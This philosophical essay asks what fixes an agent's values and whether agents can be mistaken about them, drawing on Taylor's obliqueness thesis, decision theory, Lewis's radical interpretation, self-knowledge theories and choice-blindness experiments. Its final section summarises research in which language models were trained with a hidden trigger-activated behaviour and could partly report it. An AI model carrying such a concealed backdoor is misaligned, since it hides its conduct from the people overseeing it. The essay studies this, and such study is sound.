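In 2024, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the obliqueness thesis, a position between orthogonality and convergence. It holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but does not lead all agents to the same values. Taylor therefore rejects both the orthogonal view, on which an agent could become more intelligent without any change in its values, and what she calls the "diagonal" view, on which all agents approach the same values as they become more intelligent. She accepts that there could be intelligent agents with many different goals. She argues mainly against Yudkowsky's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which she takes to imply that an agent's intelligence and values are separate parts that could be combined in any way.

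One of her arguments concerns bounded rationality, the rationality available to agents with limited time and computing power. No such agent can calculate exact expected utilities in a complicated world. Less intelligent agents therefore tend to have rough and inconsistent preferences, while more intelligent ones are under pressure to remove the inconsistencies, because otherwise others could exploit them with something like a money pump. So how well an agent's preferences fit a utility function depends partly on its intelligence. This seems right, but it mostly limits the form of an agent's values, since an agent with a perfectly consistent utility function could still want only to make paperclips.

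Taylor's argument from logical induction also applies to the content of values. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a market in which computer programs bet on which statements are true. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets, and the market prices serve as probabilities. As the market runs, the probabilities become more accurate and more consistent with one another.

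Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. Two versions of the method could end up assigning different probabilities to such a statement. But the method usually cannot identify these statements in advance, and it keeps adjusting their probabilities to fit everything else it has learned. Taylor suggests that an agent's values may behave similarly. If an agent stored its judgments about utility as statements of this kind, they would shift as it reasoned, but they could settle somewhere different from another agent's. The argument depends on how closely real agents resemble this model. An engineer might still be able to build an agent whose utility function was separate from the part that learned.

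In her argument from symmetries, Taylor says that people who think hard about ethics are more likely to accept certain conclusions that seem strange at first. Two examples are that it would be better for one person to be tortured than for an enormous number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye, and that a person's identity does not depend on being made of the same atoms. Reflection often leads people to notice that two things they valued differently are alike in every way that seems to matter, and they change their values to match. Taylor expects a superintelligence to find many more such symmetries.

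As with future Tuesdays, however, noticing that two things are alike changes someone's values only if they consider the remaining differences irrelevant. People who already care about other people may extend that concern as they notice more similarities. A paperclip maximiser might go through the same process and revise its view of which objects count as paperclips, without coming to care about anyone.

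Taylor also argues that one can exchange parts of an agent's values for beliefs without changing how it acts, and that agents must restate their goals as their picture of the world changes. She does not claim to know how strong the overall effect is. She roughly guesses that values are three degrees away from the diagonal, which would mean that agents nearly converge, but she is not sure what question she is answering with this number.

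Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on these questions, replied that her thesis might make little practical difference. If superintelligent machines could still end up with different values, only some of which people hold or ought to hold, it would matter as much as ever which machines people built. He added that Yudkowsky and others had long expected values to change with reflection. He then asked whether she was making the more troubling claim that no superintelligence could share the values people have now, so that humanity would have to choose between keeping those values and building a superintelligence.

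Taylor doubts that the human brain has one part that holds values and another that holds beliefs, because people change what they care about as they learn, talk and argue. They may also switch between calling kindness an end in itself and calling it a means to their own happiness, while behaving in much the same way. If she is right, it may be unclear which values a machine would need in order to share ours.

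## What makes it true that an agent values one thing and not another?

If it is unclear which values a machine would need in order to share ours, that may be because it is unclear what gives anyone their values. An agent can be mistaken about its values only if there is some fact about what they are. Very different combinations of beliefs, values and skill can produce exactly the same behaviour, so behaviour alone may not determine what an agent values.

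### Trading beliefs against values

Ruth is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. Staying dry with her hands free has a utility of 10 for her, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has 8, and getting wet has 0. Taking the umbrella gives her 8 whatever the weather. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she takes it.

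Now suppose we say instead that she thinks the chance of rain is 80%. We can still account for all her choices if we adjust her utilities. In each state (each way the weather might turn out), we multiply every utility by the state's old probability and divide by its new one. This multiplies her utilities for rainy outcomes by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those for dry outcomes by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

| Beliefs about rain | Action | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
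|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds (0.5, 0.5) | Take umbrella | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Even odds (0.5, 0.5) | Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Likely rain (0.8, 0.2) | Take umbrella | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Likely rain (0.8, 0.2) | Leave umbrella | 0 | 25 | 5 |

The same adjustment works for every action Ruth could take. Expected utility is the sum of P × U over all states, where P is a state's probability and U is the utility of the action's outcome in that state. If we replace P with P′, which must give every state some probability, and U with U × P/P′, each product is still P × U. We therefore cannot tell from Ruth's bets which description is right. Suppose Ruth doesn't mind whether she wins a prize if it rains or the same prize if it stays dry. She may think the two are equally likely and care equally about the prize in both, or she may think rain is four times as likely but care four times as much about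 what she gets on a dry day. Taylor used this exchange of beliefs for values in arguing for her obliqueness thesis.

In the likely-rain description, carrying an umbrella and staying dry is worth 5 to Ruth in one kind of weather and 20 in the other, so her utilities vary with the state. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms under which an agent's preferences fit only one set of probabilities, as long as each outcome has the same utility in every state. This assumption, known as state-independence, leaves only the even-odds description of Ruth.

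But her choices cannot show that the assumption is true. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) explains that Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of dependence on the state, such as preferring tea to coffee if it rains and coffee to tea if it doesn't. They do not rule out the likely-rain description, because it yields the same preferences as the even-odds one. We could even say that all agents who satisfy the axioms have the same beliefs, and attribute every difference in their behaviour to their utilities. Sometimes a description with varying utilities is also more natural. If Ruth is getting married outdoors today and will postpone the wedding if it rains, she may well care more about her comfort on a dry day.

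As Baccelli points out, this problem affects beliefs more than desires. On both descriptions, Ruth would rather have her hands free than carry an umbrella, and would rather carry an umbrella than get wet. The exchange cannot make her want to get wet. But it leaves an agent's desires less settled in states to which the agent gives no probability. If a man never takes any precaution against floods, he may be certain that there won't be one, or he may not care what happens to him if there is. If he is certain, we can't learn from his choices what he would want in a flood.

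We could ask Ruth whether she would rather have a rainy day under an umbrella or a dry day carrying one. She should be indifferent if the even-odds description is right, and should much prefer the dry day if the likely-rain description is right. But nobody can choose the weather, so this question, like Dreier's question to Maurice, is about a preference that Ruth could never act on. Baccelli argues elsewhere that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) rejects the usual view that the problem is solvable only when agents can influence which state comes about.

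Economists who treat utilities as mere summaries of preference see no problem here, because both descriptions summarise the same preferences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the opposing view that they describe different psychologies. Multiplying all of Ruth's probabilities by ten changes only the notation, like measuring a table in different units. But moving from even odds to likely rain turns a utility of 8 into 5 in one state and 20 in the other, so it cannot be a mere change of scale. If this is right, at most one of the descriptions is true of Ruth, and something other than her preferences must make it true. For instance, her brain might store an estimate of the chance of rain separately from how much she cares about each outcome. If it stored only the products of the two, perhaps neither description would be truer than the other.

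### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Both descriptions assume that Ruth always chooses what is best by her own standards, which people often fail to do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation, much as a utility function scores outcomes. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner therefore includes all the agent's skills, habits and biases.

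Suppose the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, and so can predict everything it will do. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this does not narrow down what the agent wants, because for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy in question.

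They then describe three "degenerate" accounts that fit any behaviour at all. Applied to Ruth, they are:

- Ruth wants nothing, and her planner would make her behave in the same way whatever she wanted.
- Ruth gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does at each moment and 0 for anything else, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Ruth gets −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

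We can also reverse a sensible account. Suppose Ruth dislikes getting wet and is fairly good at avoiding it. If we negate both her reward function and her planner, so that the planner treats rewards as penalties, we get a woman who loves getting wet but consistently acts against her own wishes, and who therefore behaves exactly like the original Ruth.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, gives us almost no reason to think that Ruth dislikes getting wet. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Any account of Ruth must contain enough information to generate her policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate account consists of her policy and a few extra lines of code, which makes it about as simple as an account can be. The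 reversed account adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is almost as simple.

This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account can be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code.

They also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify how strong each of Ruth's biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people would have to separate how much they wanted the chocolate from how much the digits affected what they would pay. Judgments about what is rational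 also differ between cultures, and people may describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

In practice, a machine trying to serve Ruth could do great harm. Without any assumptions about her rationality, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function that fits her behaviour and under which the machine falls short of the best possible result by at least half of the largest shortfall any policy could produce.

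Yet people judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that no one could derive them from observation alone. But their theorem covers only what an agent does, not how it works inside. Two machines could have the same policy even if one calculates how to keep dry and the other looks up each action in a long list. The theorem leaves open whether some further fact makes one account of an agent's values true. However, anyone who looked inside would still have to decide which part was the planner and which was the reward function.

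### Telling ends from means

Even if people are fairly rational, their choices may not reveal what they want for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for healthier ice cream if she chose them only for her health.

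Systems often learn what people want from their choices between short sequences of events, on the assumption that people choose the sequence containing more reward. But people also consider what each sequence will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that when they do, a system with unlimited data about choices between single steps will learn a reward function that matches how promising each situation is, not how good it is in itself. That reward function doesn't distinguish instrumental values from terminal ones.

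Even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. Marklund and colleagues describe a simple world with a neutral resting state, an unpleasant preparatory state with a reward of −1 per step, and a goal with a very large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the resting state and usually has to wait a long time before it can try again. If the learned reward function gives the preparatory state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, staying there forever may maximize the learned reward, even though it is the worst possible policy by the person's real values.

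One way to separate ends from means is to break the connection between them and see what the agent still pursues, as in Yudkowsky's penicillin example. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar test on a language model navigating a grid. When a locked door blocked the route, the model always collected the key and reached its goal. When the door was removed, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In another layout, where one path contained a key, it favoured that path and picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

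We cannot tell from the percentages alone whether the model collected keys because of its values, its beliefs or its planner. It might have come to value keys, it might have failed to notice that there was no door, or it might have had a habit of collecting keys because they are so often useful. Further tests could help, for example telling the model that the key opens nothing.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such tests could ever settle the matter. If a mouse runs towards some cheese, it might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. We could test these possibilities by swapping the cheese for another kind, or making it impossible to eat until tomorrow, but we could always describe the goal more finely. In another example, the mouse will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, so wandering at random looks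 the same as trying to reach the hole. Looking inside the system doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers who train a program to detect goals must first choose examples of systems that have them.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to do so only show how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong. A mouse that ignores cheese when it is full gives us good evidence about what it wants, even if some finer questions remain. Perhaps nothing about the mouse settles all of those questions, in which case its goal is partly indeterminate.

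### Interpretation and charity

Donald Davidson and David Lewis thought that assumptions about what is reasonable are part of what it is to have beliefs and desires, not just an aid to guessing what people want. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and wants. Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis uses two principles to do this. Rationalisation requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Charity requires that he believe and desire roughly what he ought to, which for desires means that his basic values should be close to ours. If two interpretations satisfy these principles equally well, there is no fact about which is true.

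Lewis later replaced these with principles of fit and principles of humanity. The principles of fit connect Karl's mental states with the evidence that produces them and with how he would act on different evidence. Lewis thought these principles would leave far too many interpretations, as the umbrella example suggests. The principles of humanity narrow them down by favouring some beliefs and desires over others. For example, they count against saying that someone wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants a life that lasts an even number of weeks. Lewis also wrote that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible".

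In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) imagines a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what he wants it for, he says he just wants it. They would naturally try to find out what he sees in it, such as whether it is a symbol of something, whether he enjoys the feel of it, or whether he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every such suggestion, Anscombe thinks they can no longer make sense of the claim that he wants it. *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes her requirement that a person "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong about the object, for example if he expects the mud to feel pleasant and it doesn't, but what he thinks he sees in it must really be a kind of good.

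The requirement that people see something good in what they intentionally do rules out very little that matters morally. Caligula can meet it because he finds torture fun, and fun is one kind of good. So can Parfit's man who wants parsley on the moon, because he likes the idea. Frey (2023) reports that many philosophers reject the requirement because they think people often do things intentionally without seeing anything good in them. Frey adds that Anscombe also thought people must know what they are intentionally doing, and that for her neither requirement makes sense without the other.

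Davidson thought that an interpreter must find other people mostly consistent, mostly right about the world and mostly attracted to what is good, all by the interpreter's own standards. McGinn objects in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* that this would rule out sceptical worries about whether the external world exists, yet such worries clearly arise. A similar objection seems to apply to values. If having desires guaranteed that most of them were for good things, nobody could sensibly worry that their whole society had terrible values, yet people do sensibly worry about this.

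### Looking inside the agent

Some philosophers ask how a desire works or where it came from, rather than whether it is reasonable. According to the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to tend to bring it about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. According to a more careful theory, to desire something is to tend to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Dennis Stampe objected with the example of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault. The thought makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He does what he believes will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one.

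One answer is that a desire is a state whose function is to bring something about, as a heart's function is to pump blood. The tennis player's belief causes the double fault, but that is not its function. Timothy Schroeder proposes instead that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process he identifies with the brain's dopamine system. On his theory, a man whose reward system responded to mud in the right way would want mud, even if no one could understand why.

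These theories have trouble with unusual agents. If functions come from evolution or design, a machine whose goal arose by accident, as in Yudkowsky's original paperclip story, might not want paperclips even while it was making them. On Schroeder's theory, a machine that had finished learning would apparently want nothing, however skilfully it pursued paperclips. His theory also implies that a creature could want sunny days without ever feeling or doing anything about them.

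Lewis's own theory also appeals to inner states. Elliott explains that for Lewis, a creature's desire is whatever physical state typically has the right causes and effects in creatures of its kind. Someone can therefore have a desire that doesn't affect him in the usual way, because he is in the state that normally has those effects in other people. How to apply this to a machine that is the only one of its kind is less clear.

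### Does charity limit values, or only our evidence for them?

Charity might be only a good way to guess what an agent values. Humans share an evolutionary history and have similar brains, so we will usually be right if we assume that a stranger has ordinary values. On this view, a basic craving for mud is unlikely but possible. We would also have little reason to assume that a machine with a very different origin has ordinary values.

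Lewis meant something stronger, because he thought these limits help define what a desire is. But he also called them "presumptive", so other facts can outweigh them. Suppose engineers build a machine with a formula that counts paperclips, a separate model of the world, and a search procedure that finds the action with the highest predicted count. If we interpreted this machine as wanting human happiness, we would have to say it was wrong about almost everything. We mainly use the principles of humanity to choose between interpretations that fit equally well, and here one fits far better than the others. Lewis could therefore accept that the machine wants paperclips.

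Someone with a stricter view of charity might deny that the machine's goal is a desire, but the machine would still make paperclips. Bostrom already allowed for intelligent systems without humanlike desires. Charity may restrict which agents have values in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a powerful machine with a bizarre goal.

It matters more for people, whose brains contain no formula that anyone can simply read. When Chappell suggested that Indy was avoiding suffering and did not care about Tuesdays as such, he replaced a strange value with an ordinary one that explained the same choices. If charity is only a way to guess what people want, his interpretation could be wrong, because Indy might really be indifferent to future Tuesdays. If charity helps to determine what people want, sometimes there will be no further fact about what they want. Ruth would be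 mistaken if she said that she loved getting wet, since she dislikes it on every acceptable interpretation. But suppose she says that she values staying dry for its own sake and not just for her comfort. If everything about her behaviour and brain fits both interpretations, and both are equally reasonable, there may be nothing for her to be mistaken about.

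## Can an agent be wrong about what it wants?

A woman may sincerely say that she values honesty above success and still lie whenever a promotion depends on it. This could be weakness of will, since people often act against values they do have. But if she never hesitates and never feels uneasy afterwards, she is probably wrong about which she values more.

People rarely doubt someone's simpler claims about what they want. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne describes an office worker, Jim, who believes that he wants a cup of tea and that his colleague Pam wants coffee. Jim could easily be wrong about Pam, who may have already had her coffee, but he is much less likely to be wrong about the tea. Byrne thinks Jim's behavior justifies this trust, since he will drink the tea if he gets it and be visibly satisfied. It would be less odd to question Jim's claim that he wants to run the company, or to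 stay single forever. Many terminal values are more like these wants than the wish for tea, because they are rarely tested.

Philosophers disagree about how people know what they want, and so they also disagree about what a mistake would be.

### Tracing thoughts back to a desire

Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, uses the example of Katherine to show how someone might find out whether she wants a second child. Katherine is watching her young son sleep when the words "have another" come into her head. She then begins to notice her reactions. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn, and she feels something like envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant. Katherine tries telling herself that she wants another child, and waits to see whether she resists the idea.

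Lawlor thinks Katherine is making an inference about causes. Katherine asks why she keeps having these thoughts, and a desire for another child would explain them. If she accepts that explanation, she may start to feel hopeful and to wonder how her family would manage a second child instead of whether she wants one.

On this account, Katherine makes a mistake if she traces her thoughts to the wrong cause. If she notices that every child she imagines is just like her son, she may realise that she wants to relive his childhood, not have a second child. She can also test an answer by living with it for a while, for instance by keeping the baby clothes. But no test is conclusive. Lawlor points out that some people find uncertainty so unpleasant that they cling to their first answer and try to live by it, so feeling settled is weak evidence of being right.

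The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker thinks rational people don't need to investigate themselves like this. He argues that someone who wants a thing will say yes to "Shall I give you this?", and anyone who understands what wanting is can then say that she wants it. Lawlor replies that Katherine could not simply answer "Shall I give you another child?" and would have to attend to the thoughts and feelings the question provoked. Lawlor accepts that a thirsty person can know at once that he wants a drink, so her account is mainly about harder cases.

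### Looking at the options

Byrne thinks people usually find out what they want by looking at the world, not at themselves. He builds on the philosopher Gareth Evans's remark that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about international affairs, not about your own mind. Byrne proposes a similar rule for desire: if doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it. By "desirable" he means having qualities that lead people to want things, such as being pleasant or excellent, so people can follow the rule without already knowing their desires.

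Byrne chose the word "desirable" over "best" because people can want an option that isn't the best, and can also not want the one that is. Suppose a friend offers him a choice between an Indian restaurant and a sushi bar. He might think the Indian restaurant is better and still want to go to the sushi bar. Or he might dislike both kinds of food and the friend's company, but know that the friend will refuse to publish his poetry if he cancels. Going to the Indian restaurant may then be his best option, although he doesn't want to go.

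The rule can fail because someone can judge an activity desirable without wanting to do it, whereas anyone who judges that it is raining thereby believes that it is raining. Byrne imagines lying miserably on the sofa on a sunny day, knowing that a bike ride would cheer him up but having no desire to go. He won't wrongly conclude that he wants to go, because he knows that he intends to stay on the sofa and that staying has nothing to be said for it, which would make no sense if he wanted to cycle.

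With that reasoning, an error shows up only when a person has the chance to act. Someone might think it would be admirable to give away a fortune, conclude that they want to do so, and never have a fortune to give. Byrne's account therefore suggests how sincere people could profess values they would not act on, by judging that something is good and assuming that they want it.

Lauren Ashwell argues in *Knowing Our Desires* that judgments of value are the wrong evidence for what one wants. A dentist may convince a patient that flossing is desirable without giving him any desire to floss. Conversely, someone may want another drink while judging that it would be a bad idea. Byrne can reply that the drink always has something in its favor, so in a weak sense the person does value it. But burning precious family photographs on a cold night also has something in its favor, since it would provide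 warmth, and hardly anyone wants to do that.

*Introspection, transparency, and desire* (Roche 2023) defends Byrne's approach by requiring a judgment about the option as a whole. Roche values music and knows a great teacher, but learning the tuba would take time he doesn't have and would hurt his back. He judges it undesirable overall, and correctly concludes that he doesn't want to learn it. Requiring an overall judgment also deals with the photographs, but it makes the extra drink harder to explain, since the drinker judges it undesirable overall and wants it anyway.

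Ashwell considers whether people might tell what they want from how things appear to them rather than from their judgments. A drink may look attractive to someone who has decided against it, while flossing may look unattractive to someone who trusts the dentist. On this view, a person could be wrong about what he wants if he relies on an old or borrowed judgment. For example, someone who remembers how good a hobby once seemed might say that he wants to continue it, then correct himself when he notices that it no longer appeals to him.

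But Ashwell thinks even this is not enough, because people can like something without being motivated to get it, and they have to pay some attention to themselves to know whether they are motivated. She also cites research finding that children recognise at about two and a half that different people want different things, before they recognise that different people believe different things. If children learned what they wanted from qualities that seemed to belong to the objects themselves, they would presumably expect everyone to want the same objects.

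### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) argues instead that people can often settle what they want by deciding what is worth wanting. A woman who is asked whether she fears unemployment considers whether unemployment is something to fear. In answering, she forms or renews her attitude, and so knows what it is. Similarly, when she asks herself whether she wants to change jobs, she weighs the reasons for changing.

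Moran allows that people can have desires they know nothing about. A therapist might convince a man that he wants revenge, although he sees no reason to want it. Moran thinks the man would then know about his desire much as he might know about someone else's, and would be alienated from it. Ordinary self-knowledge fails when someone cannot make up their mind, or when their desires don't respond to what they decide. The woman who professed honesty may have decided, for good reasons, that honesty matters most, while her motives stayed the same. If she deliberated further, she would probably say the same thing, so she would have to look at her behaviour to discover the problem.

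Lawlor objects that Moran replaces the question of what an agent does want with the question of what to want. Katherine, in Lawlor's example, can ask whether to want another child, considering her finances and her family, but she can also set those considerations aside and ask whether she does want one. She might find that she does and still decide not to have one. She might also pursue something as though she wanted it and then realise that she doesn't.

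Moran accepts that the link between desire and judgment is loose. He admits that someone might want to do something precisely because it is trivial and disgusting, and still recognise the desire as his own. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, concludes that if deliberation can reveal desires at all, it must be about what is attractive to the person, not about what is good. But whether a new job is attractive to someone depends partly on what they already want from a job. They would need to know some of their desires before they could begin deliberating, so deliberation cannot be how people know their desires in the first place. Webber prefers Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that desires affect how the world appears to us, and that we can learn about them by paying attention to those appearances.

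### Judgments that help make themselves true

Moran may still be right that judging can change what a person wants. In *The Verdictive Organization of Desire*, Baker defends a limited version of this claim, about what someone wants most. He thinks the strength of a desire depends both on how strongly it motivates a person and on how intense it feels, and that a desire can be strong in one way but weak in the other. For example, a woman might be delighted to find her office clean but make no effort to clean it, yet walk through the rain for a cup of coffee that she will barely enjoy. Baker thinks there is no clear answer to which she wants more, because motivation and feeling have no common scale. Both also vary with mood and circumstances.

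He compares the woman's own judgment to a judge's ruling. A law that bans vehicles from a park may not settle whether skateboards count. If a judge rules that they do, police and lawyers will follow the ruling, and it becomes part of the law. This can happen even if the judge only meant to report what the law already was. Likewise, if the woman concludes that she wants a clean office more than coffee, she will tend to plan accordingly and use her willpower to put the clean office first. Her dispositions partly determine how strong her desires are, so reaching the conclusion may make it true.

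The judgment can also be false. One desire may already be clearly stronger, just as the law is often clear before anyone goes to court. Or the judgment may have no effect, because people don't always act on what they conclude. In Baker's view, then, saying that one values honesty most could help make it true, but only if the judgment influences what one does.

Baker admits that if the woman knew there was no fact about which she wanted more, she would have no evidence for either answer. She might then have to form an irrational belief to resolve her indecision. However, few people know that their desires are indeterminate in this way, and most who reach such a conclusion experience it as a discovery.

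### When people defend a choice they did not make

Psychologists have tested how well people keep track of their own preferences. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face in each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even when they could look for as long as they liked and the faces were dissimilar, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. The researchers call this choice blindness.

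Participants explained choices they had not made as confidently and in as much detail as choices they had made. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so these could not have been their original reasons. Others mentioned features of the face they had chosen, which suggests that some trace of the first choice remained.

The effect extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall 2010) reports that shoppers noticed no more than a third of swaps between jams or teas they had just compared. They missed at least half of the swaps even between jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

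These people were wrong about what they had chosen, and some were wrong about why. It is less clear that they were wrong about what they wanted. Many may have had no settled preference between the two faces, so they could honestly find something to like in either. The swap might also create a preference. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in earlier studies came to like the substituted option more within seconds.

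People's moral opinions seem more likely to be settled than their tastes in faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight terrorism. The researchers then secretly reversed two of the statements, using a paper slip that peeled away. Someone who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

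The experimenter asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Participants noticed 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three independent raters who did not know the original answers judged the recorded explanations, and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their first opinion at least once.

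The researchers excluded neutral answers, which a reversal would not change. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice that it had changed, but even those who answered at the extreme ends of the scale missed 31.4% of the reversals. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice the changes than the rest.

Hall and colleagues hesitate to conclude that these participants had no real moral opinions, since that would imply that half of Sweden had no articulated view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also doubt that the scale was at fault, because participants often argued well for the reversed answer. Participants may simply have forgotten an answer and trusted what seemed to be their own written record. But forgetting may not fully explain the result. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness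 to occur*, whose title states its conclusion, reports that 88 participants detected 40.5% of 264 changes to their ratings.

The theories of self-knowledge explain the same participant's answer differently. On Lawlor's account, he may have attributed his answer to a conviction that did not cause it. On Moran's account, the participant may have reconsidered surveillance and decided to support it, in which case he was wrong about his earlier opinion but right about his present one. Baker's account could apply if he was torn at first and the new opinion affected what he did later. The experiment did not track participants' later decisions, so it cannot show whether either opinion affected those decisions.

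### When two questions get opposite answers

Choice blindness experiments involve deceiving people about what they said, but preference reversals occur without deception. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with a total of 261 male undergraduates. Each student chose between pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

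Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student about these two bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | His prices, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 25/36 to lose 150 points | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 35/36 to win 400 points | 1/36 to lose 100 points | 400, 400, 400 |

The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B all three times, but he priced A higher each time. If he were willing to buy and sell at those prices, a dealer could sell him A for 500 points, let him exchange it for B, and buy B back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 100 fewer points. He said he was satisfied with his bids and choices when asked.

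Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the risk, usually not far enough. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that would lose money on average.

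If the student has a single ranking of the two bets, at least one of his answers misrepresents it. He might prefer A but have chosen badly, or prefer B but have set prices badly. But perhaps he had no ranking until someone asked, and each question led him to construct a different one. Then neither answer misreports an existing preference, though he would be mistaken to think that both expressed one stable preference. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* raises the further possibility that people's choices vary by chance. That may account for some reversals, but this student gave the same pattern of answers three times.

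Lichtenstein and Slovic add that "one need not call this behavior irrational". The student could still expose the conflict through reasoning, by comparing his answers and asking which he would keep. Lawlor and Baker disagree about whether he would then be discovering his preference or forming one.

### Wanting something and being disappointed by it

People also make mistakes about how satisfied they will be. Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, bases an account of self-knowledge on this. He is concerned with desires tied to the prospect of pleasure, as when a diner reads a menu and wonders what she wants. On his view, if she orders a dish expecting a certain pleasure and doesn't get it, she didn't know what she wanted.

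Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues gave a well-known example of such disappointment in *Immune Neglect* (1998). They asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after winning or losing tenure, a permanent university post, and compared the predictions with reports from people who had already won or lost it. The assistant professors expected losing tenure to make them much less happy for several years, but those who had lost it were about as happy as those who had won it. Gilbert and Wilson think people make this mistake partly because they don't foresee how well they will come to terms with bad news.

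The professors may still have been right to think they wanted tenure. If a professor wanted it only because she thought it would make her happy, she had a false belief about how to become happy, and better information could change her mind. But she might have wanted to spend her life on research whether or not it made her happier. Marcus's test does not apply to that desire, or to the wish that a sister should live, which doesn't depend on one's own pleasure.

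An option may also have no fixed amount of satisfaction to predict. In *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Jane Ebert asked photography students to keep one of two prints they had made. Students who could still change their minds liked their prints less than students whose choice was final, and students did not foresee this difference. How much they liked a print therefore depended partly on whether the choice was final.

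### Language models describing themselves

Language models are a useful comparison because researchers can train a tendency into a model and then ask the model about it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to always pick the riskier option in multiple-choice decisions. The training examples never described this behaviour. When asked about its attitude to risk, the model described itself with words such as "bold". Models trained to make safe choices described themselves as cautious, and a model trained to write insecure computer code rated its own code as less secure.

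The models therefore did more than repeat descriptions from the new training examples when they described themselves. Betley and colleagues also trained some models to behave differently when a particular trigger appeared in a prompt. These models could sometimes report having this hidden tendency, but they could not name the trigger when asked directly.

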